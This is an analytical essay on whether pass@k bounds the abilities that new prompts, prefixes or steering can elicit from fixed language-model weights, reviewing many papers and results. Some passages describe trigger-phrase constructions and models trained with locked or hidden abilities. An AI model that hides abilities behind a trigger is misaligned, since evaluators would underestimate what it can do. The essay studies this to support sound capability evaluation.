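*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure between the cap and the average. Its coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of answers drawn from one distribution that are at least N times as likely under that distribution as under another. The paper compares a model with the data it learned from, but the definition applies equally well to an elicited and a default configuration. A high value then means that the default covers the elicited answers poorly.

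The reweighting proof then needs only a small change. Right answers that became less than N times as likely contribute at most N · p to the elicited success rate, and all the others contribute at most Cov_N, so

q ≤ N · p + Cov_N.

Suppose an elicited configuration succeeds 50% of the time, and 10% of its answers are at least 100 times as likely as they were by default. The default success rate must then be at least 0.4% (40% divided by 100), so about 173 default attempts are enough to match the elicited configuration's 50% chance of success. This holds no matter how much more likely that 10% of answers became.

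A small KL divergence keeps the coverage profile small. *The Coverage Principle* proves that Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N). If the divergence is one nat, at most 17% of the elicited answers can be at least a thousand times as likely as they were before elicitation.

Chen, Huang and colleagues call good coverage both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N. It is sufficient in the sense that, with a perfect score, a small multiple of M draws from the default brings its success rate to within about Cov_M of the other distribution's. To show necessity, they construct a task where the correct answers are exactly those at least 2N times as likely under the other distribution as under the default. N default draws then find a correct answer at most half as often as a single draw from the other distribution does.

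That shows the bound can't be improved in general, but a large shift doesn't always help. If someone tells a model to answer in French, nearly every answer it gives is far more likely than it was under an English prompt. M, the KL divergence and the coverage profile are all huge, yet the model may be no better at the problem. The inequalities can rule out a large gain when the shift is small, but they don't show whether a large shift helps.

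*The Coverage Principle* also tests whether the profile predicts success better than KL divergence does, using small models that learn to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% followed another. KL divergence from the training data fell throughout training, but the model's coverage of the rarer graphs got worse in the second half. The profile predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did at large N. In another experiment, KL divergence grew in proportion to path length while the profile stayed about the same. The models and tasks are simple, but the length result supports the concern that KL divergence is not very informative for long answers.

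In principle, one can estimate these quantities for a real model by sampling answers with the elicited configuration, computing their probabilities under both configurations, and taking the ratios. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that this is normally impossible for pretraining, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the training data. But anyone with access to a model's probabilities can do it for two prompts to that model. A sample can estimate an average or a share, but not the largest ratio over all possible answers, so M usually remains unknown.

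### Why a new prompt escapes the bounds

The bounds so far require knowing M or the KL divergence to relate the default configuration to the elicited one. A new prompt x′ replaces π(y | x) with π(y | x′), and the definition of a language model does not determine how much these can differ. If answers have a limited length, some M exists for any two prompts, but nobody knows a useful value in advance. To find one, a researcher would have to run the new prompt and compare its answers with the default ones. That run would also measure the success rate directly, making the bound unnecessary.

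A constructed example shows that pass@k on one prompt cannot mathematically bound what another prompt will elicit. If a model solves some problem once in a trillion attempts, we can define a second model that gives identical probabilities for every input, except that when the input contains the phrase "seven copper kettles", it writes a correct solution 99% of the time. The second model is a legitimate language model because any rule that assigns probabilities to the next token is one, and a neural network can easily detect a fixed phrase.

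The twins have the same default distribution, so even infinitely many default samples could not distinguish them. Each has a pass@10,000 of about one in a hundred million on the problem. With the phrase in the prompt, the second twin almost always succeeds, while the first still almost always fails. So no formula that uses only the default distribution can predict what a model will do under every prompt. The reweighting bound still holds for the second twin, with an M of about a trillion.

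The example refutes a mathematical claim but doesn't show how common such behaviour is. It is fair to object that nobody would train such a model by accident, and that ordinary models respond to similar prompts in similar ways. Milder versions are possible, though. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout one stage of a model's training data. When the prompt included "Think duck duck goose", accuracy on MATH500 was 6% without the edit and 17% with it. Other researchers have deliberately trained models with locked abilities.

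The forced-opening bound does apply to one kind of prompt, a hint added directly after the question. For a base model, the prompt and answer are one continuous text, so adding the hint there is the same as forcing the answer to open with it. If the model could have written the hint itself, default samples will sometimes include it. For a ten-token hint whose tokens each have a probability of one in a thousand, that happens on average once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. The bound doesn't apply to text placed before the question, because that text isn't an opening to the answer.

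Activation steering raises the same difficulty because changing the activations changes the output distribution. A scaffold with tools can also supply information that is not in the weights.

### Unlimited attempts, and samplers that forbid some answers

If k grows without limit, pass@k bounds what elicitation can achieve, but the bound is the same for every model. Any answer that a prompt can bring out must have some probability by default, so enough default attempts will find it.

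A language model computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_i is the score of token i.

Softmax gives every token, and therefore every finite string of tokens, a positive probability. If a problem has any correct answer that fits within the length limit, the probability p that one sample is correct is above zero. The probability that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, then shrinks towards zero as k grows, and pass@k tends to 1. This holds even for an untrained network with random weights. No prompt can therefore beat pass@k with unlimited k, but only because no success rate can exceed 100%.

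*Beyond Pass@k* gives a case where the limit is within reach. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers among them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. The paper also shows exactly what pass@k measures as k grows. Let G(τ) be the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

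The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) concentrates near τ = 0 as k rises. At k = 1,000, half of it lies below a success rate of 0.07%. The proposed alternative is to report G(τ) itself at a chosen reliability τ. On a harder version of the same task, the base model had a higher pass@k than its RL-trained versions at large k, but its G(τ) fell sharply once the required success rate reached 2.5%. G(τ) describes a model's reliability better than pass@k does, but it also measures the default configuration, so it doesn't bound what a new prompt can achieve either.

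In practice, many evaluations don't sample from the full softmax distribution. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches a threshold such as 0.95 and drops the rest. Suppose that at some step the four possible tokens have these probabilities:

| Token | Full distribution | After top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 93.75% |
| B | 6% | 6.25% |
| C | 3% | 0 |
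| D | 1% | 0 |

Suppose every correct answer needs token C at a particular step, where the model gives C a 3% probability and truncated sampling removes it. Pass@k is then exactly zero for every k. If the model succeeds 80% of the time after C, sampling without truncation would succeed on 2.4% of attempts, and at least once in a hundred attempts 91% of the time. Forcing C would raise the success rate to 80% per attempt. With the same weights, pass@k therefore stays at zero under truncation but approaches 100% without it as k grows.

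Samplers usually apply temperature before top-p, in which case a lower temperature makes this worse. At a temperature of 0.6, token A rises from 90% to 98.5%, and top-p then also removes B. Yue and colleagues used this combination of settings, as did *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026).

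A model can usually reach a right answer by many routes, and blocking some of them only lowers the success probability p. But if a problem remains unsolved after thousands of truncated attempts, the sampler may have made it impossible, and the model could solve it with top-p turned off. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* says that pass@k credits a model for any correct solution within its sampling distribution. That is accurate, but the distribution includes only what remains after truncation.

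### When pass@k is higher than any attempt can reach

Pass@k can also greatly overstate the ability that anyone could elicit. If a model guesses the result of a future fair coin toss at random, it is right half the time, and at least one of ten independent guesses is right 99.9% of the time. No prompt, steering vector or scaffold can make a single guess right more than half the time, because neither the weights nor the input contains any information about the result. Pass@10 is a valid upper bound here, but elicitation cannot reach it.

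*Transformation-Augmented GRPO* keeps k at or below 32 because a very large k makes it more likely that flawed reasoning will reach a correct answer by chance. A smaller k reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it also makes pass@k more likely to miss rare correct solutions.

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers inflates the figure further. *Mining or Synthesis?* works this out for a verifier that accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. If a model is right with probability a, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

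(1 − a)ε / (a + (1 − a)ε).

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers (ε = 1%), about 4% of the answers it accepts are wrong when the model is right 20% of the time. When the model is right 0.1% of the time, 91% of accepted answers are wrong, and its apparent pass@100 is 67% while its true pass@100 is under 10%. A slightly faulty verifier therefore misleads researchers most on hard problems, where they most want to know about rare abilities.

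*Mining or Synthesis?* tested this by replacing 20% of the answers in a training set with "0" and sampling from Llama-3.1-8B. The model matched the false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 attempts per problem, compared with 4.3% with two.

People who have to choose one answer without a reliable verifier face a related problem. Under best-of-N with an imperfect score, more samples bring more right answers, but also more wrong answers that happen to score highly. Apart from logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from a better distribution by something of the order of

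C/N + √(N · ε²).

C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better distribution to its probability under the default one, averaged over answers drawn from the better distribution. ε² is the score's average squared error on default answers. As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises, so accuracy can improve and then decline. They observed this on GSM8K with a publicly available scoring model.

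Huang and colleagues also give a method that avoids this decline. It keeps a high-scoring answer only with a limited probability, so that rare answers with mistaken scores can't dominate, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. But they prove that no method using only default samples and imperfect scores can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(C · ε²), however many samples it draws. Even when coverage is excellent and pass@N is close to 100%, the person choosing among the answers will still sometimes pick a wrong one.

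## What can no prompt make a fixed model do?

The bounds from probability theory fail for a new prompt because nobody knows in advance how much it will change the model's answers. But a prompt of limited length can carry only a limited amount of information. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 2¹⁵⁶, ten-token prompts, so choosing one conveys about 156 bits. An answer sheet for 500 questions with four options each has 4⁵⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so specifying one takes 1,000 bits.

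If the model always gives its most likely answer, each prompt produces one answer sheet. Ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10²⁵⁴ of the possible sheets. Prompts would have to be at least 65 tokens long for there to be as many prompts as sheets.

A ten-token prompt can still produce the correct answer sheet, because the answers to real questions follow from the questions and the prompt only has to get the model to work them out. The counting argument limits how much information about the answers the prompt itself can supply, which helps distinguish supplying answers from eliciting an ability.

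Suppose the right answers to 500 questions were chosen at random, so that neither the questions nor the weights contained information about them. A typical prompt would score 25%. Someone who knew the answers could search all the ten-token prompts for the best match, which might score about 56%, but hardly more. Reaching 90% this way would take about 686 bits, or 44 tokens. So if a ten-token prompt raises accuracy on 500 real questions from 25% to 90%, it can't have done so by encoding the answers.

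This reasoning doesn't apply to a prompt written for a single question. An AIME answer has only 1,000 possible values, so a single token in the prompt can encode it.

### Prompts fitted to the test

The 56% in the lottery example is a warning for anyone who chooses a prompt by its score on a benchmark. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, give a general limit on this effect. (A hard prompt is one made of ordinary text tokens.) They compare a prompt's success rate on N sampled questions with its success rate on all the questions the sample came from. With probability 1 − δ, the gap for every prompt of at most L tokens is no larger than

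( √(8L · ln V) + √(0.5 · ln(1/δ)) ) / √N,

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For ten tokens, 500 questions and 95% confidence, the formula gives a gap of 137 percentage points, which rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a gap below 5 points would take about 376,000 questions. A more basic argument, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to each prompt and adds up the chances of error, does better and limits the gap to about 33 points with 500 questions. That is close to the 31 points gained in the lottery example.

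Yu and colleagues also show that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. For a sample of 500 questions, they can construct a model and a full set of questions where some prompt of about 231 tokens is overfitted to the sample. With that prompt, the model answers the whole sample correctly but at most 5% of the full set. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions reveals the overfitting, and takes far fewer questions than the formula suggests.

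Another check is to run the same prompt search on a model with random weights, which has no abilities to draw out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using a trained prefix, a set of learned vectors placed before the text. The prefix scored well above chance but barely beat a rule that always picks the most common label, apparently because it had learned from its training data which label was most common.

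Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* that information limits also apply to a user's description of a task. In their example, a patient's pain has some level between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. All levels within the same tenth look identical to the model, so its best guess is the middle of the tenth. This leaves an average loss that more training or a larger model would not remove. If the ideal prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the loss is 1/(2400σ²), or about 0.17 nats for σ = 0.05.

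Their general result is that if a family of tasks needs more information than the prompt delivers, the model will confuse some of the tasks and make errors. This limit comes from how much the prompt communicates, so a fuller description relaxes it. It matters little for a benchmark problem, where the question already states the task completely.

Mguni and colleagues also derive a minimum loss for models whose safety rules forbid some outputs. If the correct probability of an emergency is 90% and a rule stops the model from giving a probability above 50%, the loss is at least 0.37 nats. In their notation, though, the set of permitted outputs depends on the prompt, so a different prompt may permit more outputs.

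### Short prompts and long answers

Yu and colleagues' other results concern length. They take a transformer (the standard design for language models) with fixed weights, put the same prompt before every question in a task, and measure the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model writes a particular reference answer.

Their theorem on short prompts covers prompts that grow more slowly than the answer, for example in proportion to the square root of the answer's length. For any transformer and any ε above zero, once the answer is long enough, no such prompt changes the average loss per token by more than ε.

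The reason is that the model divides its attention at each step among all earlier tokens, using a softmax over scores. The weights limit how large the scores can be, so ten prompt tokens lose influence as thousands of answer tokens accumulate. But that limit can be high. A token that scores 12 above the others gets as much attention as about 163,000 of them combined. A trained model could therefore keep following a short instruction through a very long answer. The paper doesn't calculate for any trained model how long an answer must be before the theorem applies.

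In an appendix, Yu and colleagues use this loss to calculate pass@k, taking e^(−loss) as the success rate of one attempt. They infer that pass@k barely rises when a prompt barely lowers the loss. For example, if the loss falls by 0.1 nats, pass@1 rises by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

That is correct for the loss of the whole answer, but the theorem limits the average loss per token. A reduction of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^10, or about 22,000. The theorem therefore allows a prompt to raise the probability of a 1,000-token answer from one in 100,000 to about 22%.

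Longer answers make this worse. In the outline of the proof, the prompt's effect on the i-th answer token shrinks like 1/i^d, with d below 1. For d = 0.5, the effects add up to about 62 times the effect on the first token over 1,000 tokens, and about 199 times over 10,000. From the shorter answer to the longer one, the average effect per token falls to about a third, but the total, which determines whether the model is likely to write the answer, more than triples.

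The formula also counts only one exact text as a success, while a verifier accepts many. A prompt could steer the model to a different valid solution, making the reference answer less likely while raising pass@1 from 1% to 50%.

This second problem can be fixed. The theorem covers every sufficiently long answer, so it limits how much more likely each accepted answer of sufficient length can become. Summing over these answers gives the reweighting bound, with M equal to about e^(0.01 × length) in the example. M is about 22,000 for answers of up to 1,000 tokens and about 3 × 10⁴³ for answers of up to 10,000. Even the smaller cap allows a very large improvement, and the larger one rules out almost nothing. The theorem sets no cap for accepted answers that are too short for it to cover.

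### Prompts that drown out the question

A very long prompt dilutes attention to the question. Take two questions with the same length and the same last token. Yu and colleagues prove that, with a long enough prompt, the model gives any particular answer to both with nearly the same probability. Their proof limits the difference in loss to

K × (answer length + 1) × (question length + answer length) / prompt length,

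where K depends on the model's weights. For a 100-token question and a 1,000-token answer, even K = 1 would require a prompt of 11 million tokens to bring the difference below 0.1 nats. A larger K would require more.

If many questions share a length and a last token but need different answers, no single enormous prompt can get the model to answer them all correctly. For 90 such questions, the average loss is at least about ln 90, or 4.5 nats, which is the loss from spreading probability evenly over the 90 answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that prompts have no scaling law like the one for training data, where more data generally helps. Their proof supports this only for prompts past the threshold.

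Dilution also explains their incompleteness theorem. For some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers to within a chosen loss, even with a new prompt for each set of answers, if prompt length grows only polynomially with answer length. The proof uses two questions that become harder for the model to distinguish as the prompt grows. But if the answers have a maximum length, someone who knows the questions can build a transformer that can be prompted to give any set of answers. Neither theorem shows which real problems an existing model could solve with the right prompt.

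The limits for very short and very long prompts do not always apply when the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's. Yu and colleagues show this with hand-built, single-layer models, so trained models may behave differently.

### Ninety competition problems

Yu and colleagues tested these ideas on 90 AIME problems from 2023 to 2025. They compared no prompt with a short instruction to give a strict step-by-step proof, a hint written for each problem, and a long prompt containing all 90 hints. They made each hint by compressing the problem's solution to about a tenth of its length. The table gives the number of problems solved with one attempt and with ten:

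| Model | No prompt | Short instruction | Own hint | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12, then 13 | 12, then 13 | 42, then 49 | 30, then 34 |
| Qwen-14B | 19, then 21 | 19, then 21 | 72, then 73 | 61, then 63 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30, then 45 | 30, then 45 | 75, then 80 | 59, then 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59, then 76 | 59, then 76 | 84, then 88 | 77, then 80 |

For every model, one attempt with a hint beats ten attempts without one. This is weak evidence about elicitation, because the hints came from the solutions. One problem gives three logarithmic equations in x, y and z and asks for a fraction built from them. The hint converts them into three linear equations, explains how to isolate each unknown and states which combination to calculate, so only school algebra remains.

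Ten attempts is also a small number to compare against. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved most of the AIME 2024 problems when sampled heavily. It may not be the same Qwen model, but the result suggests that many more default attempts might have matched the results obtained with hints.

The short instruction changed none of the eight counts. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their theorem and also report that the instruction usually moved the first mistake later in the answer. The exact match is odd, because two batches of random samples usually differ by a few problems even with the same prompt. The answers did vary, since LLaMA-70B solved 15 more problems when given ten attempts. The description of the experiment doesn't give the temperature. We can infer little about other short prompts from one instruction that failed to help.

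With all 90 hints, the models did worse than with the right hint alone but much better than with none. In one failure, the model applied a counting method from another problem's hint to the logarithm problem and answered 13 instead of 33. The extra hints seem to have distracted the models rather than drowned out the question, since the models still solved dozens of different problems. The long prompt was only about nine times as long as a typical solution, so the theorem probably didn't apply.

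### What a prefix can do to attention

A limit on abilities might instead come from how a model uses its prompt. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies trained prefixes that add learned vectors at every layer. Any text placed before the question is a special case of such a prefix, so if no prefix can make a model do something, no prompt in that position can either.

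Suppose that a token in the question gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other tokens. If a prefix takes half of the attention, those shares become 30%, 15% and 5%. The general rule is

new share = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix).

The prefix can't change how much attention the question's tokens receive relative to one another, although training the weights can change this freely. If the prefix has only one vector, the layer's output becomes a mixture of the old output and a fixed vector.

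But this proof covers a single layer whose inputs are otherwise unchanged. Petrov and colleagues show that the changed output of one layer can alter the attention ratios in the next, though less freely than training can. So their theorem doesn't rule out any particular behaviour for a model with many layers. They then tested small transformers on lists of digits:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy with a trained prefix |
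|---|---|---|
| One of four tasks learned in training | 22% to 25% | 90% to 98% |
| Sort upwards and add one, after learning each separately | 0% | 93% |
| Sort downwards, after learning only to sort upwards | 0% | 0% |
| Replace each digit by the number of times it occurs | 0% | 1% |

Without a prefix, the model had no information about which of the four familiar tasks to do, so it did one at random. About a quarter of these attempts succeeded, so ten or so would be as likely to include a success as one attempt using a prefix with 95% accuracy. For these tasks, the prefix only reduced the number of attempts needed.

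In Petrov and colleagues' tests, the default model never both sorted the digits and added one, but a prefix of trained vectors made it do so almost every time. If the digits follow the same format as in the other tests, there are about a billion possible lists, so the prefix can't have stored the answers. A configuration could plausibly go beyond any practical pass@k this way, by combining skills that the model doesn't combine by default. But Petrov and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, and the default model may succeed occasionally despite its recorded accuracy of 0%. There may also be no text prompt that has the same effect as the prefix.

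On the counting task, a small change to the weights reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trained values reached 0%. So the prefix didn't fail simply because it had too few trained values.

It is less certain whether attention explains the failures. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but the prefixes still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention does not explain the failures. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a prefix that takes attention away from the question changes the overall pattern even if relative attention within the question stays the same.

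*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probabilities to the tasks seen in training and updates them as it processes its input. On this view, a prompt is evidence about which task the network is facing. The paper then derives which tasks the best possible prompt can reach and which require changes to the network's weights.

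Suppose, for example, that a predictor has learned only from coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A prompt with equally many heads and tails makes it predict a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But if that toss is heads, its prediction rises to 68%. No sequence of past tosses makes it go on treating the coin as fair, because it assigns no probability to the coin being fair.

If a large language model worked exactly like this, it would have a definite limit. But nobody can list the tasks in its training data or say which combinations of them count as new.

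### Prompts that reach almost anything

Other results show how much a prompt can do. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation of a short Wikipedia passage. With prompts of up to ten tokens, they succeeded more than 97% of the time when the chosen token was the passage's real next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability.

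They also picked target tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. For Falcon-7B, they found working prompts for 46% of the targets. The prompt length needed was almost unrelated to how unlikely the token was at first. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

So a very low default probability is poor evidence that no prompt can produce an output. That weakens the configuration claim less than it might seem, because the researchers knew the target while they searched. Naming one token from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, the most a single prompt token can carry. The experiment shows that prompts can control an output someone already knows, but solving a problem requires finding an output that nobody has supplied.

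A prompt can also supply a method. Qiu, Xu and colleagues proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes and seven kinds of instruction, such as moving left, writing a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0. The model runs the program by writing out its steps as a chain of thought. The prompt is finite and works for inputs of any length, so it can't list all the answers.

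This rules out any theorem that every fixed transformer has some computable task that no prompt can make it do. But Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand, assumed exact arithmetic, and replaced softmax with hardmax attention, which gives all its weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The theorems of Yu and colleagues depend on attention being diluted as the text gets longer, which hardmax prevents, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

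A trained model would also make mistakes. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would finish 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 tries. A tool that runs the program would avoid this problem, but adding one changes the scaffold as well as the prompt.

### Why a failed search settles little

Some conditions rule out added ability. A short prompt can't supply many answers that neither the questions nor the weights determine. If there is a known limit on how much more likely any prompt can make an answer, the gain from prompting is limited too. No prompt can make an exact Bayesian predictor perform a task that its training excluded. Bhargava and colleagues derive a test, computed from the weights, that proves a prompt of a given length can't produce certain outputs from a single attention layer. Applying any of these conditions to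 a whole model requires knowing how it responds to every possible prompt.

Researchers usually have much weaker evidence, a list of prompts that didn't work. Testing a million ten-token prompts per second for a year would cover about one in 3 × 10³³ possible prompts of that length. If one in 100,000 of those prompts works, a search of 10,000 random ones would have about a 90% chance of finding no working prompt, even though about 10⁴² exist.

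Guided searches do much better than random ones, but their failures are also hard to interpret. Bhargava and colleagues used one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for longer ones, because each did best in its own range. With only one method, they would probably have missed some prompts that worked, so they treat their success rates as lower bounds. A better search might reach many of the 54% of random targets that they failed to reach on Falcon-7B.

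Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some prompt of polynomial length reaches a given loss is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so a prompt search that is both fast and reliable in every case is unlikely. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a transformer and a task, so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even for a single question with a single answer.

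This is a worst case, because the proof builds the transformer to fit the puzzle. Useful prompts for trained models may be far easier to find. But it does illustrate that proving no prompt works may require ruling out an astronomical number of prompts, whereas anyone can confirm that a particular prompt works by running it on new questions.

On reasoning problems, a search that scores prompts by the probability of one reference solution, as in the definition by Yu and colleagues, may also reject a prompt that leads the model to a different correct solution. Scoring with a verifier avoids this, but when every attempt fails, all the prompts score zero and the scores can't guide the search.

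Petrov and colleagues suggest that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. That is reasonable for their sorting model, which has a single layer whose attention they could inspect. In a large model, the same failure could equally mean that the model has the skills but training didn't find a prefix that elicits them.

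## Do different prompts change pass@k?

Theory doesn't settle how far a new prompt can change a model's success rate, so it has to be measured. The ideal experiment runs the model under two prompts with the same weights, sampling settings and verifier, and plots pass@k for both up to a large k. If the curves start apart and then meet, the better prompt only reduces the number of attempts the model needs, but if the gap remains at large k, the model is solving problems with that prompt that it didn't solve with the other.

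Most studies of prompts stop at k = 1. They can show that two curves start apart, but not whether they meet.

### Chat templates on base models

A chat template is fixed text placed around a question to make it look like part of a conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks under four prompts: four worked examples, a template from DeepSeek's R1 work, Qwen's own template, and the bare question. The table gives the accuracy of one attempt:

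| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 1.5B model, mean of five | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

With its weights unchanged, the larger model solves none of the 500 MATH500 problems under one prompt and 345 under another. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like its training data.

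Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so it gives one answer per problem. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show how often random sampling would have succeeded. If the larger model solved every problem 1% of the time under the R1 template, it would need about 117 attempts per problem to match the 69% it gets from the bare question. At 0.01%, it would need about 11,700. They did measure pass@8, but only with whichever template made each model most likely to answer the question at all, so we can't use those figures to compare templates.

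They also found that a badly matched template can ruin a model's reasoning, which RL then restores. Part of the gain from RL may therefore only make up for a bad prompt, as may have happened in the curriculum study by Cai and colleagues.

### Worked examples

The same experiment suggests that worked examples help on some problems and hurt on others. On MATH500, the smaller model scored 17 points higher with four examples than with Qwen's template, and the larger model scored 11 points higher. On the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024, the smaller model solved none with examples and the larger model solved one, compared with six and five with Qwen's template.

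*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian technology company Yandex, gives a likely reason. It compares a new base model with several others. The developers found that reasoning scores depended heavily on the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt. Longer reasoning in the examples generally raised scores on MATH500, though not equally for every model. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so the developers removed them. Without examples, base models often make formatting errors and their results vary a lot between samples, so the developers drew many samples and reported pass@k.

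This approach uses extra attempts to make up for a less helpful prompt. Yandex also reports scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench that give a rough idea of how well this works:

| Base model | One example, one attempt | No example, one attempt | No example, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% | 82.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% | 59.8% |

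The example seems to lower the AliceAI model's score by 10 points and raise Nemotron's by 16. Nemotron scored higher with eight attempts and no example than with one attempt and the example, so the example helped it less than the extra attempts did. The example may not explain all of these differences, because Yandex also changed the sampling settings. It used a temperature of 0 with the example, but without the example it used a temperature of 1.0 and penalised tokens that had already appeared.

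By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 38.1% with one example, but without examples its scores stayed close to zero in every setting Yandex tried. Yandex left it out of the zero-shot results, which go up to 32 attempts on some benchmarks, and gives no exact zero-shot figures for it. If it solved 2% of the LiveCodeBench problems in eight attempts without the example, and all the problems were equally hard for it, it would need about 190 such attempts to match one attempt with the example. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would push the number up.

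For a model like this, a low pass@8 without worked examples in the prompt would be very weak evidence about what the weights can do. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k with a single prompt and no worked examples, so their curves could be much too low for some base models and about right for others.

### Why several prompts can beat one

So far, each model has used one prompt for all its attempts at a problem. One can also divide the attempts among several prompts.

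Suppose prompt A solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solves the others, while prompt B solves only the other half, with the same probability. Ten attempts with A cover about 50% of the problems, and no number of further attempts with A would exceed 50%. Five attempts with each prompt cover about 97%, because every problem gets five attempts with a prompt that can solve it, and all five fail with probability 1/32.

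This depends on A never solving the other half. If A solves each of those problems 1% of the time, 276 attempts with A alone also reach 97%. If A solves each 0.01% of the time, it takes about 27,700 attempts. So the same advantage for mixed prompts could be a modest reduction in attempts or a gain that no practical amount of sampling with A would match.

Splitting the attempts helps more generally when two prompts are about equally good. Let f_A be the probability that n attempts with A all fail on a given problem, and f_B the same for B. If half the attempts use each prompt, they all fail with probability √(f_A · f_B). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, averaging over the problems gives

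mean of √(f_A · f_B) ≤ √(mean of f_A × mean of f_B).

If prompts A and B have the same pass@n, splitting n attempts evenly between them does at least as well as using either one throughout. It does better if A and B have different chances of solving at least one problem. But if B is much weaker than A, splitting can do worse than using A throughout. For example, if B never solves any problem, the split does only as well as n/2 attempts with A.

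Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a related theorem with two similar conditions. The chance of solving a given problem must vary between the prompts, and no prompt may be much worse overall than the default. They conclude that varied prompts reduce failures faster as attempts increase, and can also leave fewer problems unsolved even with unlimited attempts. A model that samples from its full softmax distribution eventually solves every problem that has a short enough answer, so only the faster reduction in failures applies to it.

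### One model under several prompts

Wang and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of whether prompts change pass@k. They drew 100 answers per problem from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks:

| Text added to the prompt | Problems solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| A role, such as mentor or innovator | 82.6% |
| A problem-solving strategy | 89.9% |
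| Lines from a nonsense poem | 81.6% |

The roles and strategies came from prepared lists that didn't depend on the problem. The nonsense text is a useful control because it changes the prompt without adding anything relevant. It didn't help, so the gain from the strategies probably comes from the instructions they contain.

In another experiment, a model first wrote ideas for solving each problem, and each attempt received one of them. The ideas came from GPT-4o-mini itself, from the older GPT-3.5-turbo, or from a pool of four models. These are the shares of problems solved within 100 attempts:

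| Benchmark | No ideas | Own ideas | GPT-3.5's ideas | Four models' ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The results are clear evidence about elicitation on fixed weights only when GPT-4o-mini generates its own ideas. Ideas from other models can add knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacks, and the pass@k curve rose further when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied them.

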